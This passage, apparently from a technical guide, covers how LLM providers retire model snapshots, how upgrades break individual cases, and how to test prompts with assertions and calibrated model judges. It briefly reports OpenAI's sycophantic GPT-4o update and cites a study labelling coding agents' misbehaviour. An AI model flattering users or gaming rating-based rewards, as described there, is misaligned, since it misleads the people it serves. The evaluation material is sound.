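Developers can pin a model by requesting a snapshot by its dated name, so that alias moves don't affect the application and they can test each upgrade before making it. *Backward compatibility*, a mirrored copy of a page from OpenAI's API reference, classifies changes between snapshots in how models respond to the same prompt as "backwards-compatible (non-breaking)". OpenAI therefore doesn't promise that a prompt will keep working when the snapshot changes, and the page recommends running evaluations as well as pinning.

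A pinned model still varies from run to run and can be sensitive to wording. The software around it may matter too. The forum post *OpenAI Responses API changes models' behavior* reports that the same models behaved differently through two of OpenAI's interfaces, sometimes substantially. According to the post, this may have happened only with fine-tuned models, which have had extra training on a customer's examples, but that had not been checked.

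Pinning also works only while the snapshot is available. The next table gives OpenAI's published terms and those in Anthropic's *Model deprecations*. Google's terms and the Claude and Gemini examples come from Kim's *When the Model Retires* (2026).

| Provider | Notice before retirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | At least six months for generally available models, three for specialised variants, and as little as two weeks for previews | GPT-5's August 2025 snapshot: announced June 11, 2026, ends December 11 |
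| Anthropic | At least 60 days for publicly released models | Claude Sonnet 4: 62 days, ended June 15, 2026 |
| Google | An "earliest" shutdown date for generally available models, and at least two weeks for previews | Gemini 2.0 Flash: date moved from March 31 to June 1, 2026 |

Providers don't always give the usual notice. On October 14, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would shut down several GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 snapshots on January 14, 2027. That is three months' notice, although OpenAI promises six for generally available models unless safety or compliance requires less. OpenAI gives no reason for the shorter period. Anthropic warns that retirement dates may differ for customers who use its models through a cloud platform.

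Using an alias doesn't protect an application from a model's retirement. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the aliases gpt-4 and gpt-3.5-turbo were due to stop working on October 23, 2026, along with the snapshots behind them. A pinned snapshot can be retired before its alias. OpenAI shut down the October 2025 snapshot of gpt-realtime-mini, a voice model, on July 23, 2026, but the alias will work until January 20, 2027.

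Developers who start testing a replacement as soon as they hear that a model will be retired may have to start again. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI recommended GPT-5.6 Sol as the replacement for GPT-5, but by November it was recommending GPT-6.1 Sol.

### Late migrations

Kim searched GitHub for commits that moved an application away from a retired model and compared their dates with the models' shutdown dates. An estimated 82% of these commits came after the shutdown.

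Two people read a sample of 300 commits and judged that 40% of the late moves in it repaired a live application, 45% were planned changes that mentioned no fault, and 14% only tidied lists of models. On those figures, roughly a third of all the moves were late repairs, so the 82% figure doesn't mean that 82% of the applications broke. Kim's search also found only commits whose messages named the old model, so it missed any developer who moved in good time and wrote "update model".

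Longer notice seems to help. After the 62-day notice for Claude 3.5 Haiku, 97% of the matched commits were late, compared with 14% after OpenAI's one-year notice for its Assistants API. But leaving the Assistants API meant rewriting code, which may have encouraged developers to plan ahead. And 97% of commits were late for one of OpenAI's vision models, even though OpenAI gave six months' notice.

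Some failures were hard to notice because the application's code caught the error and returned something plausible. One feature that identified dog breeds always answered "Golden Retriever". The refund shop could have the same problem if its code handles occasional errors by replying "We'll get back to you soon", because after a shutdown every customer would receive that message.

Few of these developers seem to have measured how the new model changed their results. Only 4.5% of commit messages mentioned an evaluation or regression suite, and 11% of the code changes added an assertion or an evaluation line. Commit messages leave a lot out, so the true share is probably higher.

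### How the average can rise while cases break

Suppose the refund shop runs the same 100 stored requests on its old model and a new one. The old model gets 80 right and the new one gets 85:

| | New model right | New model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Old model right** | 73 | 7 | 80 |
| **Old model wrong** | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| **Total** | 85 | 15 | 100 |

The new model repaired 12 cases and broke 7, so nearly 9% of the requests that used to work no longer do. The total scores don't show this, because a rise from 80 to 85 is compatible with any number of broken cases from 0 to 15.

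The shop also needs to know which requirements the broken cases violate. If the 12 repaired replies used to apologise too often, and the seven broken ones promise refunds after 30 days, the shop is worse off with the higher-scoring model.

Some of the changes may be run-to-run variation, and even the overall gain of five is weak evidence of an improvement (McNemar's test, p = 0.36). The shop should run the reversed cases several more times on both models before drawing conclusions from them.

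### The early evidence

In 2023, Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared dated versions of OpenAI's models and reported large shifts in GPT-4's behaviour. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied that a model can respond differently to the same prompt without losing capability. In that case, a different prompt could restore the old results.

The distinction matters to somebody who wants to know whether models are getting worse, but is less reassuring to a developer whose prompt hasn't changed. If a new version of the model puts formatting marks around the refund assistant's JSON, it has lost no ability, but the payment system can't parse the reply until somebody changes the prompt or the code.

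Ma, Yang and Kästner studied the problem from the developer's side. They wrote four prompts for detecting toxic messages: a short instruction, the same instruction placed after the message, a detailed instruction, and a short instruction with two worked examples. They tested each prompt on five GPT-3.5 models, using 1,000 comments from news-style discussions and 174 GitHub discussions.

They treated every pairing of an older and a newer model as an update, which gave ten updates and 80 combinations of update, prompt and dataset. Accuracy fell in 58.8% of the combinations, and 10.9% of individual predictions went from right to wrong. Most of the ten updates skipped at least one intermediate model. In their accuracy figures for the four updates between consecutive models, 16 of the 32 combinations lost accuracy, so a prompt was about as likely to get worse as better.

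One of the four model changes happened behind an alias, when gpt-3.5-turbo switched from its March 2023 snapshot to its June one. The short prompt's accuracy on the 1,000 comments fell from 76.7% to 67.1%, while the accuracy of the prompt with worked examples rose from 73.3% to 77.4%. A developer who had chosen the more accurate prompt in March would have been using the less accurate one after the change.

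Accuracy is a poor measure on that dataset. Only 41 of the 1,000 comments were toxic, so a program that called every comment harmless would have scored 95.9%, more than any model achieved with any prompt. The changes in accuracy mostly reflect how often the models wrongly flagged harmless comments. Ma, Yang and Kästner report similar results for F1, a score that depends on how well a model identifies the toxic comments. In the more balanced GitHub set, toxic discussions accounted for 42.5% of all discussions but 90% of the predictions that broke, a difference that an average over all discussions would have hidden.

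### Reversals in newer models

In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) found the same mixture of repairs and breakages in much newer models. They ran each of 900 tasks 50 times per model on GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, changing only the model's name. The tasks were 500 knowledge questions (SuperGPQA), 100 olympiad maths problems (Omni-MATH) and 300 prompts with exact instructions (IFBench).

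They counted a task as reliably better or worse only if its success rate changed by at least 20 percentage points and a statistical test indicated that chance was an unlikely explanation. To check this method, they randomly shuffled each task's results between the two models and repeated the analysis 1,000 times. They found essentially no reliable changes in the shuffled data.

| Update | Tasks | Change in average | Reliably better | Reliably worse |
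|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Knowledge | +2.3 points | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Maths | +7.3 points | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Instructions | +1.9 points | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Knowledge | +1.4 points | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Maths | −4.1 points | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Instructions | −3.9 points | 6.7% | 13.3% |

These shares are probably higher than they would be in most applications. Xu and Wu chose benchmarks on which the models got many tasks right on some runs and wrong on others. They rejected three well-known tests because only 7% to 27% of the questions they tried from each gave such mixed results. A refund assistant that already handles most requests reliably has fewer borderline cases that could get worse.

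The drop on exact instructions supports the point that Narayanan and Kapoor made about GPT-4. IFBench checks each reply twice, first as written and then ignoring some surface formatting. From GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, the average score fell by 3.9 points on the strict check and by 0.04 on the lenient one. Almost all of the loss was in formatting, so it would matter a great deal to software that reads the replies but very little to a person.

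Xu and Wu also measured how much a developer would learn by running each task only once per model. For each task, they picked one of the 50 runs at random, across these two updates and the direct move from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 Sol. This single comparison showed a right answer followed by a wrong one in only 87 of the 202 reliable regressions. It showed the same pattern in another 88 tasks that were not reliable regressions, including eight where the new model was reliably better.

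### Predicting which cases will break

A developer can't run every live request 50 times on two models. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) looked for warning signs that require less computation. They studied five updates to open-weight models with seven to nine billion parameters, within the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families. They also included the update from Llama 2 to Llama 3 as a boundary case, because the new model was much stronger. The six benchmarks covered multiple-choice questions, maths and programming.

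Across the five updates, the new model failed between 2.6% and 55.2% of the cases that the old one had got right. The highest rate was for Mistral on a set of hard maths problems. Its average accuracy rose by 1.8 points, but the new version failed 248 of the 449 problems that the old version had solved.

Sheng and Lu tested two groups of signals. Signals in the first group come from a single model, such as its confidence, the probability it assigns to its own answer. Those in the second compare the old and new models, for example by how much more probability the new model assigns to its own answer than the old model does. They scored each signal by the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen broken case as riskier than a randomly chosen intact one, so guessing scores 0.5.

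No signal was best everywhere:

- On multiple-choice questions, the new model's confidence worked best. It scored 0.82 to 0.85 on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test.
- On easy school maths, confidence was usually enough.
- On harder maths, comparing the versions' probabilities improved the prediction for three of the five updates.
- On programming, such comparisons helped most often, but one of the two test sets had only 10 to 17 broken cases per update.

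Combining several comparisons rarely did better than using the best one alone. The old model's confidence was also an unreliable predictor of breakages. It worked fairly well on multiple-choice questions but much less well on programming. From Llama 2 to Llama 3, the old model tended to have been more confident about the MMLU-Pro questions that broke.

These scores depend on knowing which cases the old model got right, and in a live application that isn't known. When Sheng and Lu included every MMLU-Pro question, the score for the new model's confidence fell to between 0.59 and 0.63. The new model also has low confidence on questions that the old model got wrong, where switching back gains nothing.

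They then tried using the signals to send the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model, which they call selective fallback:

| Update and task | Broken cases caught by the new model's confidence | Caught by comparing the versions | Effect of the comparison on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2 to 2.5, school maths | 40.0% | 26.7% | −0.3 points |
| Llama 3 to 3.1, programming (MBPP) | 15.4% | 30.8% | 0 |
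| Gemma 1.1 to 2, programming (HumanEval) | 0% | 29.4% | +1.8 points |

Fallback can lower accuracy because some requests sent back to the old model are ones that only the new model gets right. The only clear gain was 1.8 points, or about three of HumanEval's 164 problems, and Sheng and Lu chose the signals after seeing the results. They present the method as a proof of concept. It would be hard to use with a rented model because most of the signals require access to the model's internal calculations. It also stops working when the provider shuts down the old snapshot.

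Model makers could reduce the problem through training. Sheng and Lu cite MUSCLE (Echterhoff and colleagues, 2024), which trains a compatibility adapter between two model versions so that fewer correct answers become wrong. They also cite a 2026 paper by Ricci and colleagues on training that limits such reversals. A company that rents its model cannot control whether the provider uses either method.

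### Moving an application to a new model

The refund shop should start by running the old model on its stored requests and saving the replies, because it won't be able to do this after the shutdown. It should also keep the requests in its own files. OpenAI scheduled its evaluation platform to close on November 30, 2026, and referred customers to another tool, Promptfoo.

A team can test a new model by running it on the same requests as the old one, with the prompt unchanged. Checking the output format first takes little effort and may be enough to rule a model out. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes such a test for a question-answering service that handles 5.3 million chats a month at the software company Verint. The service's model, Claude 3 Haiku, was about to retire. Two of the 11 possible replacements couldn't consistently produce the XML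 (a structured text format) that the service needed. A third, Qwen3-32B, had a similar problem until the researchers added examples of correct output to the prompt.

Casey and colleagues next compared how often each model gave a correct answer, gave an "I don't know" response, or broke the style rules. They also required response times to stay about as short as before. They chose Qwen3-32B for most of the service and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite where it had to process files. On Verint's own test questions, Qwen3-32B answered correctly about 10 percentage points more often than the old model (90% interval 4 to 16). The selection rules used totals, so they didn't require anyone to check which formerly correct answers had become wrong.

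OpenAI advises developers to compare cost as well as outputs and speed, and averages can be misleading for cost too. In Xu and Wu's tests on exact instructions, the median number of tokens per request rose by 13% from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, but the 95th percentile rose by 68%. With similar increases, the shop would pay slightly more for a typical request and much more for its longest ones.

With both sets of replies, the shop can sort the reversals by requirement. Ma, Yang and Kästner argue that developers should test groups of similar cases, because single predictions flip too often and an overall average is too coarse. For the shop, one group might be late returns and another damaged goods. It could accept a few clumsy apologies but refuse to release a model that now consistently promises refunds for late returns. The groups should also cover requirements that the prompt never mentions,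 since Yang and colleagues found those nearly twice as likely as stated ones to show a large drop in performance after an update.

Adapting the prompt makes sense only after that, and the evidence on how much it helps is mixed. Casey and colleagues rewrote their prompt for Nova 2 Lite by hand, with Amazon's optimiser and with a research tool called MIPROv2. None of the new prompts was clearly better than the one written for Claude 3 Haiku. Kim cites the paper *PromptBridge* (2025) as evidence that moving a prompt to a different model can greatly reduce accuracy unless someone optimises it again.

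The two results may differ because some prompts are more closely fitted to a particular model. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) tested system prompts on models other than the one an optimiser had tuned them for. On the single task tested, accuracy was on average 1.4% lower than with each model's usual prompt. A plain prompt may therefore transfer to another model more easily than a heavily tuned one.

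*Prompt Migration* (2025) describes a cautious procedure in which developers edit only the prompts that fail on the new model, rerun the tests until they pass, and then run a wider set of regression tests. The wider set matters because fixing one error at a time can overwrite an instruction that other cases depend on. *Stabilizing Black-Box Prompt Optimization with Textual Regularization and Signal Aggregation* (2025) also describes this risk.

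Stored requests won't cover everything that customers send, so the shop should release the new model gradually. It could first run the model on copies of live requests without sending the replies or making payments. Then it could use the new model for 5% of customers, keeping each customer on one model so that nobody gets two different answers. At 10,000 requests a month, that would produce about 500 replies a month. A fault that affects 1% of requests would probably appear in about five of them, enough to find if code or a person checks the replies.

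During the release, the shop needs to be able to switch back to the old model quickly. If the model's name is in a settings file, the shop can change it without editing the program, but Kim found that 94% of the migrations required changes to source code. The shop should store the old prompt with the old model's name and restore both together, because the adapted prompt may work badly on the old model.

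The shop can't return to the old snapshot once it retires, so it has to plan around the notice period. According to *Prompt Migration*, the software company Tursio took a couple of months over its first move and a couple of weeks once it had a fixed procedure. With Anthropic's minimum notice of 60 days, a first move at Tursio's pace would leave no time to switch back. A shop that needs two weeks for testing and four for a gradual release would have about two and a half weeks left to do so. After that, it would have to replace a bad model with another new one, so it should also keep the test results for its second choice.

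## Automated checks and the errors they make

A stored request becomes an automated test only when a computer can mark the reply as passed or failed. For the refund assistant, ordinary code can do some of this marking and a model judge can do more, but both will sometimes pass a bad reply. The results are still useful if the developer knows roughly how often this happens.

### Turning a complaint into a check

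Suppose the shop's developer finally hears about the empty "clause" field. Correcting the prompt would fix it for now. To find out if the fault ever comes back, the developer can also:

1. save the request that failed, along with its policy and dates, and add a few similar requests
2. name the requirement that the reply broke, which is that every decision must cite a clause of the policy
3. choose a check, which in this case is a line of code
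4. set a threshold for how many replies must pass
5. run the check after every change to the prompt, the model, the policy or the surrounding code.

A check that tests the general requirement covers more than the complaint that prompted it. For example, a test that the reply cites a real clause number applies to every reply the assistant writes, whereas a test that a reply about a blender cites clause 5.1 covers only that request.

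Some thresholds are easy to set. If invalid JSON stops the payment system, the shop can't allow any invalid output. Others involve a trade-off. Suppose 95% of the assistant's messages are acceptably polite and the developer checks 20 of them. Requiring all 20 to pass would block a release 64% of the time even though nothing had got worse. Requiring at least 18 to pass would block it only 8% of the time, but about one time in five it would let through a version whose rate had fallen to 80%.

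Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026), in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, find no widely accepted standard for how many tests are enough for an agent. Teams use their own judgement, for example by covering the unusual cases they can think of or choosing a failure rate they consider acceptable.

### Checks that work without a judge

A code assertion is a line of code that fails the test unless a condition holds. The shop can use assertions for the parts of its three main requirements that don't depend on meaning, such as valid JSON, a real clause number and the refund deadline. Assertions take almost no computing power to run and always give the same result for the same reply.

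Code can check an agent's actions as well as its text. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (Kohl, Kruse and colleagues, 2026) describes tests that engineers at BMW and Amazon Web Services built for a prototype assistant for drivers. The software keeps a trace, a record of every step the assistant takes. In one test, a customer gives a new phone number, and code searches the trace to confirm that the assistant passed that number to the tool for updating customer data. The tool call should be the same whatever language the customer uses, so the engineers can reuse the check with a translated message.

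If the refund assistant could issue payments, the shop could assert that the assistant called the payment tool once, for the right order. The assertion would still pass if the assistant's message told the customer that there would be no refund. An assertion about the sequence of steps can fail even when the agent reaches the right result, because it may have taken a different route. The sequence does matter for Kohl and colleagues' second agent, which diagnoses faults in cloud systems. It has to look at the system's design before its error logs because many services produce similar errors.

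A reference answer is a stored correct output that a program compares with the new one. This works well for the decision field, where "refuse" either matches or doesn't. For the message, a program can score how similar the two texts are in meaning, but somebody has to choose the passing score. "You can have a refund" and "You can't have a refund" share almost every word, so a similarity score may not distinguish them. Reference answers also go out of date. If the shop extends its return period to 60 days, a stored "refuse" for day 45 becomes wrong, and the assistant will fail the test for following the new policy.

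Metamorphic tests need no stored answer. The developer changes an input in a way that should have a known effect, then compares the two outputs. For the refund assistant:

- changing the customer's name should not change the decision
- adding a story about a ruined birthday party should not change it either
- moving today's date later may turn an approval into a refusal, but never the reverse.

Ma and colleagues suggest a similar test for a model that writes code. The developer describes one function in 100 equivalent ways, such as "sort a list" and "arrange list elements in order", and expects at least 95% of the results to work.

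Run-to-run variation can produce false alarms in these tests, so the developer has to run each version several times and compare how often the assistant approves. Metamorphic tests also miss mistakes that affect both versions equally. If the policy counts the 30 days from delivery, an assistant that always counts them from the order date will still pass all three of the tests above. A fourth test that changes only the order date would expose this mistake, because the change should make no difference.

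The last method replaces the model with a stand-in, usually called a mock, which returns invented replies. The mock can return an empty "clause" field, broken JSON or the error returned after a model is retired, so the shop can test how its own code responds. These tests are fast and free because no model runs, but they can't detect a bad prompt.

Kohl and colleagues also combine mocks with a real model. In one test, prepared replies take the conversation through a greeting and a check of the vehicle. The real model takes over when the customer asks for winter tyres, and code checks that it books an appointment for them. The engineers can therefore test a late stage of a conversation without relying on the model to reach it. They run the cheap tests of single components first, and test the whole agent only if those pass.

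### Growing the test set with the prompt

Lee and Kahng (2026) argue in *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* that developers should build their test set and their prompt together. They interviewed five practitioners who work on applications such as banking chatbots and call summaries. The practitioners based most of their edits on a quick "gut-check" and only occasionally ran a formal evaluation. At one company, staff could review outputs about once a month. At another, three developers spent an hour or two sending about 100 queries, and settled on the prompt if the results looked good. Test cases were often just a list in a shared document.

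Lee and Kahng then built a program that turns each failure into test cases. It works in a cycle:

1. The program invents inputs that the current prompt will probably handle badly.
2. The user marks each response as correct or incorrect, and gives a reason for any incorrect one.
3. The program invents three similar inputs, and the user marks those too, to see whether the reason applies more widely.
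4. The program suggests a change to the prompt, which the user can edit or reject.
5. The new prompt runs on every stored case. A model judge, which has the user's earlier marks as examples, gives provisional marks that the user can correct.

Sixteen university students used the program to write prompts for moderating comments. Each student wrote one prompt for a campus forum and one for restaurant reviews, with up to ten minutes for each. They wrote one with the full program and the other with a basic version that gave no suggestions and required them to invent their own test cases. Afterwards, the students labelled 20 real comments that they hadn't used as test cases, and the researchers compared these labels with the model's decisions.

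| Average per student | Full program | Basic version |
|---|---|---|
| Match with the student's own labels (F1) | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| Test cases | 14.2 | 7.9 |
| Words in the final prompt | 111 | 81 |
| Prompt versions saved | 4.3 | 3.9 |

The better match with students' labels was statistically significant (p = 0.024), but the number of versions did not differ significantly. The full program's test cases were also better at exposing wrong responses. Students marked the response as wrong at least once for 52% of them, compared with 27% of the basic version's.

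The study can't show how much of the improvement came from the growing test set, because the full program also suggested wording for the prompt. In a simulation, Lee and Kahng replaced the students with fixed rules for rejecting comments, and ran one cycle with and without the reason and the three similar inputs. Accuracy on held-out comments rose from about 40% to 50% with these steps and to 43% without them, so the extra cases and explanations probably helped.

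The human study was also small and short, and its participants were students who had taken a course in AI or had similar experience. They labelled the 20 comments just after writing each prompt, so using the program may have changed both what they wanted and how well they expressed it. Moderation has only two possible decisions, so it is easier to mark than a refund message.

No controlled study seems to have shown that suites like this reduce failures in released products. Lee and Kahng didn't release anything. Kohl and colleagues report that their tests made faults easier to trace and helped keep faulty agents out of use, but they collected no figures on this and call for a large comparison of development with and without such tests. There is also less evidence from ordinary software than one might expect. Kohl and colleagues cite a review that found few exact figures for the benefits of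 automated testing, and studies with conflicting results on whether writing tests before code is worthwhile. The best evidence for prompts comes from single cases such as Claude Code's word limits, where a broader set of evaluations revealed harm that the earlier set had missed.

### How well judges agree with people

A model used as a judge can check things that code can't, such as whether a given clause supports a decision. Developers usually validate a judge by measuring how often it agrees with people, but when most outputs are good, a judge that passed every output would also have a high agreement rate.

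Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges in March and April 2026, collecting about 541,000 judgments. The judges had to pick the better of two replies. On MT-Bench, the right choice is the one that human experts preferred. On JudgeBench, it is the one that is objectively correct. The table gives the share of correct choices and, in brackets, kappa, which corrects for chance agreement:

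| Judge | MT-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% (0.51) | 96.4% (0.84) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8% (0.49) | 95.6% (0.88) |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.6% (0.46) | 81.2% (0.61) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.1% (0.47) | 66.4% (0.28) |
| Qwen 3 8B | 81.0% (0.41) | 64.5% (0.29) |

Norman and colleagues stress how far kappa falls below raw agreement. On MT-Bench, part of that gap probably comes from ties, because the agreement percentages leave out pairs that people considered equally good. If kappa left them out too, 85% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.7.

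The difference between the two tests matters more to a developer choosing a judge. These five judges are within four points of each other at predicting which reply people prefer, but 32 points apart at recognising which one is correct. Llama 3.3 ranked fifth of the 21 judges on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench. The refund shop could perhaps use it to judge tone, but shouldn't trust it to decide whether a clause supports a refusal.

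Consistent verdicts can also be biased. Qwen 3 8B gave almost the same verdicts when Norman and colleagues reran it, yet it favoured one position, first or second, 69% of the time on pairs it judged in both orders. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a milder position bias. A developer can detect this bias by swapping the order of the replies, or avoid it by having the judge mark one reply at a time. Reply length had almost no effect on the verdicts, although earlier research had found that judges preferred longer replies.

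Judges seem to do best with narrow questions. For *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), three people labelled each of 200 records of coding agents at work. Three model judges agreed well with them on specific points, such as whether the agent had exhausted the available resources. The judges struggled to decide whether an agent had followed its instructions, because this required tracking everything it did through a long log. The shop would therefore do better to ask "Does this message promise a refund?" than "Does this reply follow the policy and the prompt?"

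A judge model's explanation may not match its score. In early trials for *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 often gave scores that were inconsistent with its written reasoning. None of the other models tested did this, including two from the same family, so developers need to check the particular judge they use.

### Correcting a judge's score

A judge can make two kinds of mistake, rejecting a good reply or passing a bad one. Suppose the shop's judge passes 98% of good replies and rejects only 60% of bad ones, which means that it passes the other 40%. It reports that 90% of the assistant's replies are good. If the true share is t, the replies that pass are 98% of the good ones plus 40% of the bad ones:

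0.90 = 0.98t + 0.40(1 − t)

If a judge passes 98% of good replies and 40% of bad ones, the share of all replies it passes is 0.40 + 0.58t, where t is the share that are good. When it passes 90% of replies, t = 0.50/0.58, or about 86%. Out of 1,000 replies, 862 are good and 138 are bad, and the judge passes 845 of the good ones and 55 of the bad ones, for a total of 900.

In general, if the judge reports a pass rate r, passes a share a of good replies and rejects a share b of bad ones, then

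t = (r + b − 1) / (a + b − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for imperfect screening tests, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to model judges. This judge would give a score of 98% to a prompt that always succeeds and 40% to one that always fails. Its score is too high when the true success rate is below about 95%, and too low above that.

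The judge also makes every change look smaller than it is. When the true rate falls from 90% to 87%, the measured rate falls only from 92.2% to 90.5%. Detecting this drop with separate samples takes about 1,770 cases per prompt if the marks are perfect, but about 4,100 with this judge.

To use the correction, the developer has to estimate a and b by marking some replies by hand and comparing these marks with the judge's. Those estimates are uncertain, so the corrected figure is too. Suppose the developer finds 50 good and 50 bad replies, and the judge marks 49 of the good ones and 30 of the bad ones correctly. If the judge then passes 900 of 1,000 new replies, Lee and colleagues' method gives a 95% interval of about 79% to 98% for the true share of good replies. The corrected figure of 86% is a better estimate than 90%, but the interval is too wide to rule out 90%.

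The developer might learn more by ignoring the judge. Marking 100 random replies by hand and finding 86 good ones gives an interval of 78% to 91%, which is narrower than the one obtained with the judge. Marking them is also less work than testing the judge on 50 bad replies, because finding that many would mean reading about 360 random ones. The developer can't save time by taking the bad examples only from replies that the judge rejected, since the judge would then seem to catch every fault.

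Lee and colleagues worked out how accurate a judge must be before calibrating it gives a more precise estimate than the same number of human marks alone. By their formula, if about 90% of replies are good, the judge has to be right about 93% of the time on both good and bad replies. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two replies, was accurate enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1 mini, a much weaker model, was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

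A weaker judge can still be worth calibrating if the developer reuses the calibration many times. The correction stays valid when the share of good replies changes, as long as the judge's two error rates don't. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that these rates can differ greatly depending on which model's answers are judged. Fiedler had judges mark two small models' answers to test questions and measured each judge's quality as a + b − 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts have no relation to the truth. On biology, Mistral Large scored 0.38 on Qwen 2.5's answers and only 0.09 on Gemma 3's. On maths, another judge scored about the same for both models (0.67 and 0.64). In the worst case, using one calibration for both models gave a confident result in favour of the wrong model.

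The refund shop could run into this when it changes models. Suppose 86% of replies are good with either model, but the new model's mistakes are more plausible, so the judge rejects only 40% of them instead of 60%. The reported pass rate rises from 90% to 93%, and the old correction gives an estimated true rate of 91%. The shop would record a five-point improvement even though the share of good replies had not changed. To avoid this, the developer has to mark some of the new model's replies by hand before comparing it with the old one.

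### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was sycophantic. The update had done well in OpenAI's automated evaluations, but it flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training reward. OpenAI initially judged that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check, and that users' ratings may have made the problem worse by favouring agreeable replies.

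Before the release, OpenAI ran automated evaluations of areas such as maths, coding and personality, and the results generally looked good. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Expert testers also talked to the model in sessions that OpenAI calls "vibe checks". Some said its behaviour felt slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. Although OpenAI had discussed that risk for some time, none of its release evaluations measured it.

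OpenAI had to decide whether a few people's impressions were enough reason to hold back an update with good results. It went ahead, mainly because users in the A/B test had responded well. The release began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

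In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (Willison, 2025), the programmer Simon Willison wrote that OpenAI's biggest mistake was letting its evaluations and A/B tests overrule testers' impressions of the model, or "vibe checks". OpenAI largely agrees, and writes that it should have paid closer attention to the testers. It has since committed to blocking a release over problems with a model's behaviour even when the only evidence is people's impressions and the A/B tests look good.

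The case is strong evidence against replacing inspection with automation. The evaluations couldn't detect a fault that nobody had written a test for, while people who used the model noticed that something had changed. The A/B test was also less independent than it looked, because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the new training had rewarded the model for getting good ratings.

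But inspection didn't work well either. The testers who said "slightly off" gave OpenAI little to act on, and those who were more specific had a different complaint. OpenAI also doesn't say how often its testers have doubted updates that turned out to be fine. If they doubt every second update, blocking a release each time would delay many good ones. Inspection can also miss faults that automated checks find, such as a small fall in the share of correct replies.

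OpenAI's other main remedy was to add tests for sycophancy to its release process. Before every later update, a computer can now check for a fault that people first sensed as vague unease and users then complained about. The tests should catch that fault if it returns, but somebody will again have to notice the next unfamiliar one.

### Knowing what to change

Even a correct score can leave a team unsure what to do. Van der Maden and colleagues, who presented their interviews with practitioners in April 2026, call this the results-actionability gap and found it in 17 of 19 interviews. One participant said their team was "collecting data without a plan". The team measured "groundedness", how well a chatbot's answers reflected its source documents, but nobody answered when the participant asked what would happen if the score was 0.5, or whether the team would withdraw the product over a bad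 score.

The researchers give two reasons for the gap. Feedback is often too general to show what to change, and even a specific result may have several causes. If a chatbot answers from company documents, a wrong answer could come from the prompt, the model, the settings or the search that picked the documents. One interviewee had to write a separate set of tests to find out which combination of parts was responsible.

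Tests that each cover one requirement make failures easier to diagnose. The same interviewee's team listed what must not happen, turned each item into a requirement and linked every test to one of them, so that a failed test showed which requirement had not been met. In the refund shop, a rise in the number of replies without a clause number gives the developer a specific problem to investigate, whereas a drop from 92% to 85% in an overall quality score could have many causes.

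The developer can then change one part at a time. Suppose the assistant uses a search tool to find the relevant clause, and refuses a refund that the policy allows. The developer can paste the correct clause into the request and run it several times. If the decisions are now right, the search was probably the problem; otherwise, the developer should look at the prompt or the model.

Van der Maden and colleagues recommend this kind of step-by-step change, along with planning the evaluation at the start of a project and recording what worked. They drew this advice from what successful teams told them and from earlier research, but haven't tested whether it helps other teams. The shop can at least decide in advance how to respond to each result. One promise of a late refund might block a release, while a few extra apologies would only go on a list of things to improve.

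### Prompts that fit their tests too well

A prompt that the developer has edited until it passes every stored case may still fail on new ones. For example, if a stored case expects the software to refuse a refund for a toaster, the developer could pass it by adding "Refuse refunds for toasters", but the software would then wrongly refuse a customer whose toaster arrived broken.

Adding cases doesn't have to make a prompt this narrow. Lee and Kahng ran their simulated users through eight cycles of finding failures and revising the prompt. Accuracy on held-out comments rose from 41% to 52% after the first cycle and reached 59% by the seventh, then stayed about the same. The revisions carried over to new comments, perhaps because each was based on a general reason and several similar cases instead of a single failure. But unlike real users, the simulated ones never changed their minds about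 what they wanted.

Automatic prompt optimisers carry a greater risk, because they may try hundreds of prompts and keep whichever scores best. In several of the experiments described earlier, such gains shrank on held-out cases, and in a few they vanished. An optimiser may also discard anything the score doesn't measure. If the shop's suite checks only the JSON, the clause and the deadline, the optimiser may delete the instruction to be polite, because the shorter prompt scores just as well.

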